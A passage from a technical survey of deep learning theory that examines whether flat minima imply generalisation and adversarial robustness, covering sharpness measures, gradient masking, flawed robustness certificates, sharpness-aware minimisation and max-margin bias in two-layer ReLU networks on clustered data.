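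The loophole also appeared in trained networks here. In 50 dimensions with noise of variance 1, a network trained on data spread uniformly over a sphere ended at a distance of 1.02 from the noise-free target, so it had memorised the noise. Most of its neurons were active on less than 10% of the data. With the same training on data from 20 lines, the distance was 0.07, and many neurons were active on 10–40% of the data.

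### Are the very flattest minima safe?

Even if some flat minima memorise, the flattest ones may not. *Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) examines this possibility for multi-index models, where the label depends on only a few directions of the input. The inputs are Gaussian in d dimensions, n is about d, and the two-layer network has m ≥ n neurons and no offsets. Flatness here means a small Hessian trace.

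The first step is to remove the effect of rescaling. Take a ReLU neuron with an input weight vector of length 1 and an output weight a. Multiplying the input vector by α and dividing the output weight by α changes the neuron's part of the trace to about α²/2 + a²d/(2α²). The minimum of this expression over α is √d·|a|, so the smallest trace the network can have after rescaling is about √d times the sum of |a| over its neurons.

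For ReLU networks the lowest possible trace is of order √d. Vardhan and colleagues show that the flattest interpolating solutions are those whose output weights, at unit input weights, are all of order 1/m. They also show that the population error of these solutions exceeds the minimum by at most order n^(−min{½, ε₁, ε₂}). The exponents ε₁ and ε₂ describe how closely a small network of the same type can match the target and how little noise the labels contain.

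The noise must be very small, with a standard deviation at most of order n^(−½−ε₂)/√m. For n = 500 and m = 5,000, the sizes used in the paper's experiments, this limit is below about 0.0006 for a signal of size 1, if the hidden constant is 1. Vardhan and colleagues say a sharper analysis should allow more noise.

They also identify interpolating solutions that generalise badly because their input weights hardly align with the directions that matter. Even after the best rescaling, these solutions have a trace of at least order √(dn). Some have a trace of exactly that order, so any bound that covers all minima with a trace up to Υ is vacuous once Υ reaches order √(dn). (For activations that grow as the c-th power of their input, the order is (dn)^(c/(c+1))·m^(−(c−1)/(c+1)).) With d = n = 1,000 and constants ignored, the flattest solutions have a trace of about 32, and such a bound becomes vacuous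 when Υ reaches about 1,000. A bound that uses only the trace limit 2/η of single-example SGD would then be vacuous for learning rates below 0.002.

A variant of the sphere construction suggests that the vacuous range starts much lower. If n = d, Gaussian training inputs are linearly independent, so for each xₖ we can find input weights, without an offset, that make a neuron active at xₖ and at no other training input. One such neuron per example fits all the labels. After the best rescaling, the trace is the average of 2|yₖ|·‖xₖ‖. If the target is a single ReLU neuron with unit weights, this average is about 0.8·√d, which is below the trace of about √d for the network that equals the target.

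The memorising network is therefore slightly flatter than the correct one, but it is badly wrong on new inputs because about half of its d neurons switch on at once. With unit input weights, its output weights are of order 1 or more, so it fails the theorem's condition on output weights. Yet it is as flat as the flattest solutions, so a flattest solution need not meet that condition when its weights are chosen to suit the training inputs. Vardhan and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that their results hold with high probability for a single network and not for all flattest networks at once. A trained network depends on the data, so this limitation matters when applying the theorem.

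Vardhan and colleagues ran their experiments on networks they constructed rather than trained. They drew random input weights with a set degree of alignment to the true directions, computed the output weights that minimise the trace, and measured the error on 1,500 new inputs. When the target was a sum of five ReLU-like terms, lower traces went with lower errors for every activation they tried. This relationship did not hold for a single ReLU term, because networks with poorly aligned weights could also reach a low trace. It also did not hold for a target that no two-layer network of this kind approximates well, where the flattest solution had a high error.

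## Does a flat minimum make a network robust away from its training points?

Flatness limits how a network responds to changes in its parameters, while an adversary changes the input. The argument that flat minima are nevertheless robust has four steps:

1. At a flat minimum, small changes to the parameters barely change the loss.
2. A small change to the input acts like a small change to the parameters, so the input gradient at the training points is small too.
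3. The output therefore changes little near each training point.
4. The predicted label stays correct under attack.

Ma and Ying prove the second and third steps for the squared loss when the network fits the training data exactly, but only within a radius limited by local smoothness. The last step also requires this radius to be larger than the adversary's. For a new input, it also requires a nearby training point with the same label.

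Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, and for them the argument can fail at the second step. The softmax function turns the network's class scores z into probabilities pⱼ = e^(zⱼ)/Σᵢ e^(zᵢ), and the loss is −log of the probability of the correct class. Its second derivatives with respect to the scores form the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, which approaches zero as one probability approaches 1. The network's confidence alone can therefore make a minimum flat, even if the scores change steeply with the input.

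### A classifier that becomes flatter but no more robust

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, use a measure called relative sharpness. It multiplies the squared size of the last layer's weights w by the trace of the loss's Hessian with respect to w. If φ(x) is the list of features that enters the last layer, one example has

κ = ‖w‖²·‖φ(x)‖²·Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ).

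Doubling w and halving φ leaves κ unchanged, so κ avoids the rescaling objection to ordinary flatness. But multiplying w alone by a positive factor s changes κ without changing any predicted label, because the scores stay in the same order.

For example, a classifier might have a single input x, features (x, 1), and two classes with weights (10s, 0) and (−10s, 0). It picks the first class when x is positive. The input x = 0.1 belongs to that class and lies 0.1 from the decision boundary at x = 0, so its true safe radius is 0.1 for every s.

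| s | κ at x = 0.1 (correct) | κ at the boundary, x = 0 | κ at x = −0.1 (after a successful attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 100 | 42 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 2,500 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.00008 | 10,000 | 0.00008 |

Raising s from 1 to 10 makes the loss at the correct input about 500,000 times flatter but does not change which attacks succeed. The curvature moves to the decision boundary. The loss is just as flat on the wrong side of that boundary, so a confident mistake can have the same low sharpness as a correct prediction.

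### Scaling trained networks

Walter and colleagues applied this scaling to ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-4, DenseNet-121 and VGG-11, each trained with SGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In one test, they used a ten-step gradient attack on ResNet-18 that could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The original network's accuracy under attack was 0%. With s = 100 it was 93%, the same as on clean images.

The improvement was only apparent, since every adversarial image that fooled the original network also fooled the scaled ones. Scaling had only hidden the gradient that the attack follows, an effect known as gradient masking. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gradient rounds to exactly zero once the correct class's score exceeds every other score by more than about 104, and a hundredfold scaling can easily produce that margin. Because scaling changes nothing else about the network, this is a clean test of whether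 lower sharpness causes robustness, and true robustness did not change when sharpness fell.

Under a much weaker attack, which took 25 steps to a Euclidean distance of only 0.025, the original network kept an accuracy of 90.33%. With large s, the loss stayed almost constant along the attack's path and then rose abruptly. On CIFAR-10, images with lower sharpness had wider flat basins around them, and the correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100. These correlations do not show that flatness widens the basin, because an image far from the decision boundary tends to have both a confident prediction and a wide basin.

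Under the stronger attack, sharpness peaked at the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept growing. Walter and colleagues call the flat region beyond the boundary the "Uncanny Valley". In a preliminary test, a single threshold on sharpness distinguished clean images from adversarial ones with 92% accuracy, although the attacks in that test were not designed to avoid detection.

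Walter and colleagues also examined an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Its basins were about 20 times as wide as those of the ordinary network, but its curvature was slightly higher, at 1.0 compared with 0.6. They attribute the higher curvature to the network's lower confidence. They conclude that flatness implies local but not global robustness.

### A certificate from flatness

Even the local guarantee from Walter and colleagues depends on assumptions. It limits how much the loss can increase when an input x of length at most 1 moves by at most δ, provided that the features change by at most L per unit change in the input and have length at least r.

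1. The features change by at most Lδ, which is at most a fraction Δ = Lδ/r of their length.
2. The last layer multiplies the features by w, so this has the same effect on the scores as a change of relative size Δ in w.
3. A Taylor expansion in w gives a first-order term, a second-order term of at most Δ²κ/2 and a remainder.
4. At a minimum the first-order term disappears. With k classes and m features, the loss increase is then at most

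δ²L²κ/(2r²) + δ³kmL⁶/(24r³).

Setting this equal to a tolerance ε gives a certified radius. The label is safe if the loss stays below log 2 ≈ 0.69, because the correct class then has a probability above ½. When the first term dominates, the radius is (r/L)·√(2ε/κ), so a fourfold cut in κ doubles it. As κ goes to zero, it levels off at (r/L)·(24ε/(kmL³))^(1/3). (The paper's general formula has κ^(−1/3) instead, because of a slip in dividing the cubic equation's coefficients.)

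Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found an error in step 4. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of individual examples can cancel without being zero. His counterexample has three training examples at x = 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0, so the best fit gives label 1 a probability of ⅔. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the formula certifies a radius of 0.030, but moving x by only 0.01, to 0.99, raises the loss for label 1 by 0.00232, about 23 times the tolerance. Ma and Ying's robustness theorem avoids the problem because it assumes an exact fit under the squared loss, where every example's gradient is zero.

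The remainder is also too small. The change in the weights has length up to Δ‖w‖, so a third-order term should grow with ‖w‖³, but the formula omits this factor. In the two-class example with s = 10, the gradient at x = 0.1 is practically zero, so the first-order term hardly matters. The formula gives a loss increase of at most 0.0013 for a move to x = −0.1, but the actual increase is 20. Restoring the factor makes the largest possible radius shrink in proportion to 1/‖w‖, and scaling up the weights then makes the certificate worse.

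Opazo's repaired certificate behaves in the same way. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and D the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. For every change d in the features,

loss increase ≤ ‖g‖·‖d‖ + (D²/8)·‖d‖²,

which gives a certified feature radius of

2ε / ( ‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + D²ε/2) ).

Dividing by L turns this into an input radius. In the three-example case, the radius falls from 0.030 to 0.00043, very close to the true value. In the two-class example, with the tolerance set so that the label cannot change, the computed radius is 0.085 for s = 1, 0.024 for s = 5 and 0.012 for s = 10, while the true radius stays at 0.1. Flattening the loss at the data weakens the sound certificate because D²/4 bounds the curvature everywhere, including at the boundary.

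Opazo tested the omitted first-order term on five CIFAR-10 ResNets and 2,048 test images, changing the features in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For a change of 0.1% of the features' length, this term was typically 10.6 times the second-order one. With a tolerance of 0.1, a radius based on curvature alone failed for 24% of the network–image pairs. The repaired limit held in every case, but it was typically 4% too high for changes of 0.001% and 38 times too high for changes of 1%. These tests changed features rather than images, and a useful certificate for images would also need a good value of L, which is hard to compute for a deep network.

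### One predictor with many sharpness values

Opazo also objects that κ depends on how the classifier's weights are written. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes ‖w‖² and can make κ arbitrarily large. Rewriting a classifier so that one class has zero weights, a standard convention, doubles κ on average compared with weights whose mean over the classes is zero. Subtracting the mean from every class's weights before computing κ removes the ambiguity.

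For a certificate, the ambiguity only changes how conservative the second-order term is. In ordinary training of five CIFAR-10 networks, the raw measure started only about 10–12% above the centred one, and weight decay reduced the difference.

The choice between the raw and centred measures matters more when the measure is used as a training penalty. Earlier experiments had rewarded high sharpness to test whether networks can generalise without flatness. Opazo took pairs of networks with identical predictions, shifted the weights of one so that its raw measure was 100 times as large, and applied one training step to both. With the raw measure as the penalty, the predictions then differed in all 45 pairs. For the five ResNets trained end to end, some predicted probabilities differed by 0.99 or more. With the centred measure, the predictions in each pair stayed the same up to rounding error.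 A change in accuracy under the raw penalty is therefore not clear evidence about the flatness of the function.

In Opazo's longer CIFAR-10 runs, networks trained with a penalty to make them sharp by the raw measure scored 10.6 percentage points lower in test accuracy than ordinary networks. Accuracy rose by 11.9 points after he removed the penalty and made scheduled changes to the optimiser. The penalty clearly suppressed generalisation, but Opazo leaves open whether generalisation requires flatness. He did not measure accuracy under attack in these runs.

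### Data augmentation and flat minima

Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of its images. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, argue that this improves robustness by leading to flatter minima, provided the copies cover a whole ball around each original. Their proof treats the network as linear for the changes involved and assumes that its derivative matrices have full rank and that the loss on the augmented data is zero.

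Under these assumptions, a ball of input changes corresponds to a ball of parameter changes, but converting between them shrinks the guaranteed radius. With the derivatives that Yoo and Yoon measured on CIFAR-100, covering an input radius of 0.5 ensures flatness only within a parameter radius of about 0.0019. Converting back guarantees an input radius of about 0.0006, almost 800 times smaller than the original.

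The theorem on flatness compares the sharpest possible solutions with and without augmentation, but training need not find those solutions. The final error bound includes the largest difference between any event's probability under the training distribution and its probability under the test distribution. This difference can be 1 for clean and adversarially altered images, and the bound is then vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

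Yoo and Yoon trained WideResNet-40-2 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them against two attacks. One took 20 steps within a Euclidean radius of 0.5, and the other took seven steps and could change each pixel by up to 8/255. In the table, "nearby loss" is the average loss after random changes to the weights, so a low value means a flat minimum. The last column assumes that an attack never corrects a wrong prediction.

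| Training | Nearby loss | Clean accuracy | Error, Euclidean attack | Error, per-pixel attack | Correct images that survive the Euclidean attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.01 | 90.3% | 77.7% | 98.5% | 24.7% |
| RandAugment | 0.46 | 95.8% | 76.3% | 99.9% | 24.7% |
| AugMix | 0.52 | 95.6% | 70.7% | 99.6% | 30.7% |
| PixMix | 0.37 | 95.8% | 65.2% | 99.5% | 36.3% |
| DeepAugment | 0.71 | 80.9% | 91.1% | 100.0% | 11.0% |

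All four augmentation methods found flatter minima by this measure, yet none of them helped against the per-pixel attack. RandAugment halved the nearby loss, but its small gain against the Euclidean attack comes entirely from its higher clean accuracy. PixMix did improve robustness to the Euclidean attack, but it also changed the training images, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of flatness. PixMix helped more against ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise, cutting the error from 30.5% to 10.6%.

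Yoo and Yoon also combined AugMix with a one-step form of adversarial training. The combination was flatter than adversarial training alone by all three of their flatness measures. Adding AugMix lowered the error under the Euclidean attack from 69.2% to 62.9% but raised it under the per-pixel attack from 94.6% to 98.4%, so the flatter network was less robust to the kind of attack used in training. Both networks were far weaker against per-pixel attacks than the one Mądry and colleagues trained.

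### Training for flatness directly

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) shifts the weights by up to a set distance γ in the direction that most raises the loss, then updates the original weights to reduce the loss at the shifted point. Adversarial training shifts the input instead of the weights.

In a linear classifier, the input changes that SAM trains against get smaller as the weights grow. Suppose the classifier predicts the class from the sign of w·x. A weight change of length γ can lower the margin by up to γ‖x‖, and an input change of length ρ can lower it by up to ρ‖w‖. On a single example, SAM therefore trains the classifier against input changes of length γ‖x‖/‖w‖. With γ = 0.05 and ‖x‖ = 10, this length is 0.5 when ‖w‖ = 1 but only 0.05 when ‖w‖ = 10. In adversarial training, the input radius stays fixed as the weights grow. SAM also applies one weight change to a whole batch,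 whereas an adversary can choose a different change for each image.

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) report that SAM made networks more robust than standard training did, with no loss of clean accuracy. They support this with a theoretical analysis of a simplified model, and recommend SAM as a substitute for adversarial training that needs less computation, but only "under certain requirements". *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) also reports that SAM gives higher robust and clean accuracy than standard optimisers such as Adam. According to Yoo and Yoon, the 2024 paper's theory covers only linear classifiers on Gaussian data.

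These comparisons don't isolate the effect of flatness, because SAM can also change a network's features, accuracy and confidence. The 2024 paper attributes the gain to features that are harder to attack. Observational studies have the same limitation. Walter and colleagues cite *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) for a correlation between flatness and robustness, but they scaled finished networks because scaling controls sharpness more precisely than SAM does. A convincing test of SAM would compare networks with equal confidence and clean accuracy, and include attacks that gradient masking cannot block.

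## Well-separated clusters: networks that generalise but are easy to attack

If inputs with different labels lie close together, no classifier can be both accurate and robust. When the classes lie far apart, such a classifier can exist, so any vulnerability must come from the network or its training. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) prove that on such data, gradient flow leads two-layer ReLU networks to solutions that classify almost every new input correctly but whose predictions can be changed by fairly small perturbations. They also construct a two-layer ReLU network that withstands much larger perturbations.

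### The cluster model

The data come from k clusters in d dimensions. Cluster j has a centre μⱼ of length √d and a single label yⱼ, which is 1 or −1. Each example is the centre of a randomly chosen cluster plus Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation σ of at most 1 in every coordinate. The centres must be nearly orthogonal. If r is the largest absolute inner product between two centres and Δ = 4σ√d·ln d, the exact condition is

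k·(r + Δ + 1) ≤ (d − Δ + 1)/10.

For d = 10,000, σ = 0.01 and exactly orthogonal centres, r is 0 and Δ is about 36.8, so the condition allows up to 26 clusters. The centres have length 100 and are about 141 apart, while a typical input is only about 1 from its centre. More noise makes the condition harder to meet, and with σ = 1 even two orthogonal clusters need about 1.4 million dimensions.

Frei and colleagues also show that the condition makes the data almost perfectly linearly separable. The linear rule sign(u·x), with u = Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ, gives the correct label for nearly every input, but it isn't obvious that a wide ReLU network generalises as well.

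### The maximum-margin bias

The network is f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ·φ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), where φ is the ReLU function, and gradient flow trains all its parameters θ. The loss on an example is either the exponential loss e^(−y·f(x)) or the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), neither of which reaches zero at any finite θ. Multiplying all parameters by α > 0 multiplies the output by α², so the predicted labels depend only on the direction θ/‖θ‖. If the network classifies all training examples correctly, scaling up its parameters always lowers the loss.

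A theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky describes this direction. If the average training loss ever falls below 1/n, gradient flow converges in direction to a KKT point of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

A loss below 1/n implies that the network classifies every training example correctly, because one mistake alone contributes at least 1/n. (For the logistic loss, this holds with logarithms to base 2.) This is a maximum-margin problem, since finding the smallest parameters with a margin of 1 is equivalent to finding the largest margin for parameters of a given size. A KKT point satisfies the constraints and the first-order optimality conditions

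θ = Σᵢ λᵢyᵢ·∇_θ f(xᵢ; θ), where λᵢ ≥ 0, and λᵢ = 0 unless yᵢ·f(xᵢ; θ) = 1.

The exponential loss shows where the conditions come from. Gradient flow moves θ along a weighted sum of the vectors yᵢ∇_θ f(xᵢ; θ), with weights proportional to e^(−yᵢf(xᵢ; θ)). As the outputs grow, the examples with the smallest margins dominate this sum. If the direction of θ converges, θ must eventually point in the same direction as the sum.

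The theorem makes it possible to analyse the limit of training without tracking the weights throughout training. Frei and colleagues prove that every KKT point has the properties they claim, so their result holds for any initial weights and any network width, as long as training reaches the required loss. However, the result concerns only the limit of infinitely long training, and a KKT point need not be a global or even a local optimum of the problem.

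Less is known about gradient descent with finite steps. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) describes a 2024 theorem showing that a modified margin keeps improving once the loss is below a threshold that depends on the step size. The theorem requires smooth networks, so it excludes ReLU networks. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies two other training methods, also for smooth networks, and defines the margin for a general norm instead of only the Euclidean norm.

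### Why the network generalises

Suppose the training set has at least k·ln²d examples. With high probability, every KKT point then misclassifies a share of new inputs of at most

4n·d^(−ln(d)/2).

In the example with 26 clusters, 2,206 training examples are enough for an error rate of at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. The chance of drawing a training set for which this bound fails is below 10⁻¹¹. These figures include all constants, so the bound is far from vacuous. But the task is easy, and the nearest-label rule would work just as well. The theorem shows that a network with far more parameters than examples doesn't do worse.

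Any method needs this many examples, up to the logarithmic factor, because it cannot learn a cluster's label without an example from that cluster. The theorem also requires an upper limit on n, about 54 million in the example for a failure probability of 1%. With exponentially many examples, some would fall close to a centre with the opposite label and act like mislabelled examples, which the proof does not allow.

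The proof starts from the KKT conditions for a single neuron:

wⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢyᵢφ′ᵢⱼ·xᵢ and bⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢyᵢφ′ᵢⱼ.

Here φ′ᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron j is active at xᵢ and 0 if inactive. Each weight vector is thus a weighted sum of training inputs. A new input has an inner product of about d with each training input from its own cluster and close to 0 with all others. Frei and colleagues show that the coefficients in these sums, added up over the relevant neurons, are of the same order for all clusters. The input's own cluster therefore contributes more to the output than the rest and gives it the correct sign.

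### One perturbation for almost every input

The robustness theorem uses the same conditions and assumes that at least a fraction c of the clusters has each label. With high probability there is a vector z = η·u, with η > 0 and a length of at most order

√(d/k)/c,

such that replacing x by x − y·z changes the predicted label for almost every new input. Only the sign of the perturbation depends on the input. The same z also works for every KKT point, so an adversary doesn't need to know the trained network.

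The argument for an input with label 1 has four steps.

1. In wⱼ, a training input xᵢ has a coefficient with the sign of yᵢvⱼ. Since yᵢ·(xᵢ·u) is positive and close to d for every i, wⱼ·u has the same sign as vⱼ for every neuron.
2. Moving x against u therefore lowers the input of every neuron with vⱼ > 0 and raises the input of every neuron with vⱼ < 0. After a short distance, all the neurons with vⱼ < 0 are active.
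3. From there, the output falls at a rate of at least order c·√(k/d), because the network responds to changes along many cluster centres at once.
4. The output at a typical new input is at most 2, so a move of order √(d/k)/c makes it negative.

A robust network would respond only to changes along the centre of the input's own cluster. Frei and colleagues build one with a single neuron per cluster, setting vⱼ = yⱼ, wⱼ = 4μⱼ/d and bⱼ = −2. At the centre of cluster j, the pre-activation of neuron j is 4 − 2 = 2 and that of every other neuron is about −2, so only neuron j is active and the slope is 4/√d. For large enough d and almost every input, a perturbation must be longer than √d/8 to change this network's prediction.

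The KKT conditions rule this network out because of its biases. Under them, wⱼ is a weighted sum of the training inputs, and bⱼ is the sum of the same coefficients. If the training inputs nearly equal orthogonal centres, wⱼ = 4μⱼ/d requires coefficients that add up to 4/d, so the bias must also be 4/d. For d = 10,000 that is 0.0004, while the robust network requires a bias of −2.

The maximum-margin problem also makes large biases expensive. A bias is a weight on a constant input of 1, whereas the data have length 100. Suppose we scale the robust network to output 1 or −1 at the 26 centres and balance its layers to make ½‖θ‖² as small as possible. The result is about 26. With 13 clusters per label, two neurons are enough to produce the same outputs:

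f(x) = φ(w₊·x) − φ(w₋·x),

where w₊ is the sum of the positive centres divided by d, and w₋ the same for the negative centres. For this averaging network, ½‖θ‖² can be as small as 0.07. A large margin relative to the size of the parameters is therefore a different thing from a large distance between the inputs and the decision boundary.

### The attack radius for 26 clusters

These are the relevant lengths in the example for an input at the centre of its cluster.

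| Quantity | Length |
|---|---|
| Distance to any other centre | 141 |
| Shortest attack on the nearest-label rule | about 71 |
| Shortest move that brings the robust network's output to 0 | 50 |
| Shortest move that reverses the sign of its output | about 71 |
| Radius √d/8 from the theorem on the robust network | 12.5 |
| Attack along u on the averaging network, √(d/k) | 19.6 |
| Attack length that the proof gives for every KKT point | 452 |

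The averaging network is clearly easier to attack than the robust one, although 19.6 is not a tiny perturbation. Spread over 10,000 coordinates, it is about 0.2 per coordinate, compared with a typical size of 1 for the coordinates of a centre. This ratio is 1/√k, so reducing it to 3%, close to the 8/255 common in attacks on images, would require about 1,000 clusters.

The last row comes from applying the proof's explicit formula for z to the example. This limit on robustness is vacuous, because a move of 141 already turns the input into the centre of a cluster with the other label. Much of the excess comes from loose estimates in the proof. It allows training inputs a squared length of about 3d, although here it is close to d, and it moves the output from 2 to −1, although moving it from 1 to 0 would be enough. With d = 10,000 and σ close to zero, the condition allows 1,000 clusters, and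 the same formula gives an attack length of about 65. The theorem therefore establishes how robustness declines as the number of clusters grows, but it is of little use for a few dozen clusters.

### Nearly orthogonal training points

An earlier paper used the same method for individual points instead of clusters. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, take n training inputs of length √d whose largest absolute inner product is r, and assume that

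n ≤ (d + 1)/(3(r + 1)).

At every KKT point, adding or subtracting a single vector, depending on the label, then changes the prediction for every training input. The vector's length is at most of order √(d/n)/c. For orthogonal inputs with d = 10,000, the condition allows up to 3,333 examples, and with that many, √(d/n) is about 1.7. By contrast, a network with one neuron per example would have a safe radius of nearly 25 around each of them.

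This theorem covers only the training inputs and, because of the limit on n, only fairly small training sets. Vardi and colleagues also prove a version that limits only the number of examples lying exactly on the margin, but it is hard to tell in advance when a trained network will meet that condition. In their experiments, the same perturbation changed almost all the labels even when the training set was much larger than the input dimension, and widening the network did not change the perturbation length required. Frei and colleagues remove both of the first theorem's limitations by requiring only the cluster centres to be nearly orthogonal, and their theorem reduces to the earlier one as the noise vanishes.

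### Changing the activation

The outcome depends on the activation function as well as on the data. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replace each ReLU neuron with

v·φ(w·x)^p/‖w‖^(p−1).

With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU neuron. For an input of length 1, a larger p multiplies the neuron's output by cos^(p−1) of the angle between w and x, so the neuron responds much less to inputs that point in a different direction from w.

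This changes how neurons turn early in training, when all weights are still small. Each training input that activates a neuron pulls it with a strength proportional to cos^(p−1) of the angle between them. Suppose a neuron with v > 0 lies between two orthogonal positive centres, 30° from the first and 60° from the second. With p = 1, both centres pull equally, and the neuron turns towards the direction midway between them, 45° from each. With p = 3, the first centre pulls three times as strongly as the second. The combined pull points about 18° from the first centre, so the neuron turns towards that centre. With p = 2, the combined pull points along the neuron's current direction, so the neuron doesn't turn.

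Min and Vidal compare the two classifiers that should result, with the K centres scaled to length 1. The classifier that averages the centres of each class fails at a radius of about 1/√K, while the one with separate centres and p ≥ 2 is safe up to about √2/2, half the distance between two centres. On the scale of the 26-cluster example, these radii are 19.6 and 71.

The 2024 paper conjectures that gradient flow from small initial weights reaches the averaging classifier when p = 1 and the robust classifier when p is at least 3 but not too large. The supporting theorem covers only the early phase of training on exact centres. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, later proved that gradient flow with a polynomial ReLU activation finds an optimally robust classifier for Gaussian clusters with orthonormal centres, without adversarial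 training.

The 2024 experiments used SGD on synthetic data with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. With p = 1, the neurons that mattered aligned with the two class averages, and with p = 3 they aligned with the individual cluster centres. Min and Vidal also trained networks with Adam to decide whether an MNIST digit is odd or even. Robustness to per-pixel attacks increased with p, and accuracy on clean images was slightly higher than with ReLU. But the neurons did not align with individual digits, so the cluster theory does not fully explain this gain.

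### Feature averaging and finer labels

The other half of the conjecture concerns ordinary ReLU networks. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of it for full-batch gradient descent with a fixed second layer, assuming that the cluster centres are exactly orthogonal and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. After a finite number of steps, every neuron's weight vector is close to a multiple of the sum of one class's centres. The network classifies almost every new input correctly, but its accuracy under attack is close to zero at a radius of order √(d/k).

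This result does not require infinite training time, which matters because the direction of the parameters may approach a KKT point only at a rate of 1/log t. But Li and colleagues assume small initial weights, a learning rate of at most order 1/d² and a dimension of at least order k¹⁰, where k¹⁰ is ten billion for ten clusters. They say these choices simplify the calculations and may not be the tightest possible. Their experiment showed the same averaging with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

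Training on labels that identify the cluster as well as the class can make the network robust. Li and colleagues train a network with one output per cluster, then add up the predicted probabilities for each class. With these labels, gradient descent aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre, and the resulting two-class classifier is robust up to a radius of order √d, the best possible order.

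A network can also fit the finer labels without being robust. Li and colleagues construct one whose output for cluster j is φ((μⱼ + s)·x), where s is the sum of all the centres in the same class. At the centre of cluster j, this output is 2d, the outputs for the other clusters of the class are d, and those for the opposite class are 0. The network identifies every cluster correctly with almost no loss, yet it is vulnerable at a radius of order √(d/k). The robustness guarantee therefore depends on which of the networks that fit the finer labels gradient descent finds.

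To test how labels affect robustness on real images, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with either two or ten classes. The two-class tasks were odd against even digits on MNIST and five classes against the other five on CIFAR-10. The ten-class networks were more accurate under Euclidean attacks on both data sets. This agrees with the theory, but ten labels also carry more information, so the comparison doesn't prove that less averaging caused the improvement. The direct evidence of averaging on CIFAR-10 comes from two new layers trained on top of an existing network, not from networks trained from scratch.

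### Why a larger network does not help

A network may need to be very large to be robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that smooth interpolation needs about d times as many parameters as interpolation alone, where d is the input dimension. A function with P parameters that fits n noisy labels more closely than the noise level must have a steepest slope of at least order √(nd/P). Keeping the slope bounded therefore requires P to be at least of order nd, whereas order n is enough to fit the labels. The result holds for data distributions that satisfy isoperimetry and for mixtures of them. Isoperimetry means roughly that any function with a limited slope stays close to its average on most inputs.

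The requirement can differ for other distributions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a lower bound of order √(n/P) for arbitrary data, so P of order n may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists later extensions, including one to common classification losses and a bound of order n^(1/d) for data in a bounded region. The n^(1/d) bound does not fall as the network grows.

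All these results limit what any function of a given size can do, but they do not imply that training a large enough network finds a smooth function. In the cluster model, training does not find one, because the theorem of Frei and colleagues holds for every width, and widening the network does not change the attack length.

Network size is also not the obstacle to robustness in this model. The robust network for 26 clusters has about 260,000 parameters, while nd is about 22 million for 2,206 examples. The network can be this small because the lower bound for noisy labels does not apply when labels are noiseless and constant within each cluster.

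### The same network under the covered-data bound

These attacks are consistent with Ma and Ying's theorems, which guarantee a small error and a safe radius for data close to the training inputs but assume the squared loss and a positive step size. Under the logistic and exponential losses the weights grow without limit, and gradient flow has no step size, so stability does not constrain its solutions.

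The averaging network shows that the conclusions would be compatible even in the same setting. Suppose the training inputs are the 26 centres, with labels 1 and −1. If we multiply the network's first-layer weights by 10 and divide its second-layer weights by 10, it still fits every label exactly. The squared length of the parameter gradient is then about 200 at every training input, counting a neuron with input 0 as inactive. Single-example SGD with the squared loss is therefore linearly stable at these weights, at every order, for learning rates up to about 0.01.

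The slope of this network never exceeds √26/100 ≈ 0.051. A new input lies about 1 from its centre, so its output is off by at most about 0.05 and its squared error is below 0.003. The slope limit also certifies a radius of 1/0.051 ≈ 19.6 around each centre, which is exactly the length of the attack along u. The network generalises because this radius is much larger than the covering distance of 1. It still counts as non-robust, since the distance between the clusters would allow a much larger radius of 71.

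## Data that a linear rule almost separates: noisy labels, adversarial training and exact error curves

In the cluster model a linear rule labels nearly every input correctly, and no label is wrong. Frei, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width*, drop the second condition and compare a network with the best linear rule, however the labels arise. They write OPT for the lowest error rate that any such rule achieves:

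OPT = min over v of P( y ≠ sign(v·x) ).

One can picture this as clean data from a linear rule, where an adversary has seen the inputs and flipped a fraction OPT of the labels. The adversary does this in both the training data and new data, but does not change the inputs.

The network is f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ·σ(wⱼ·x) with m neurons. The activation σ is a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a number α between 0 and 1. The output weights aⱼ stay fixed at ±1/√m, and SGD trains the input weights wⱼ on the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is the logistic loss of the previous section. Each step uses one new example, so the network has no fixed training set to interpolate.

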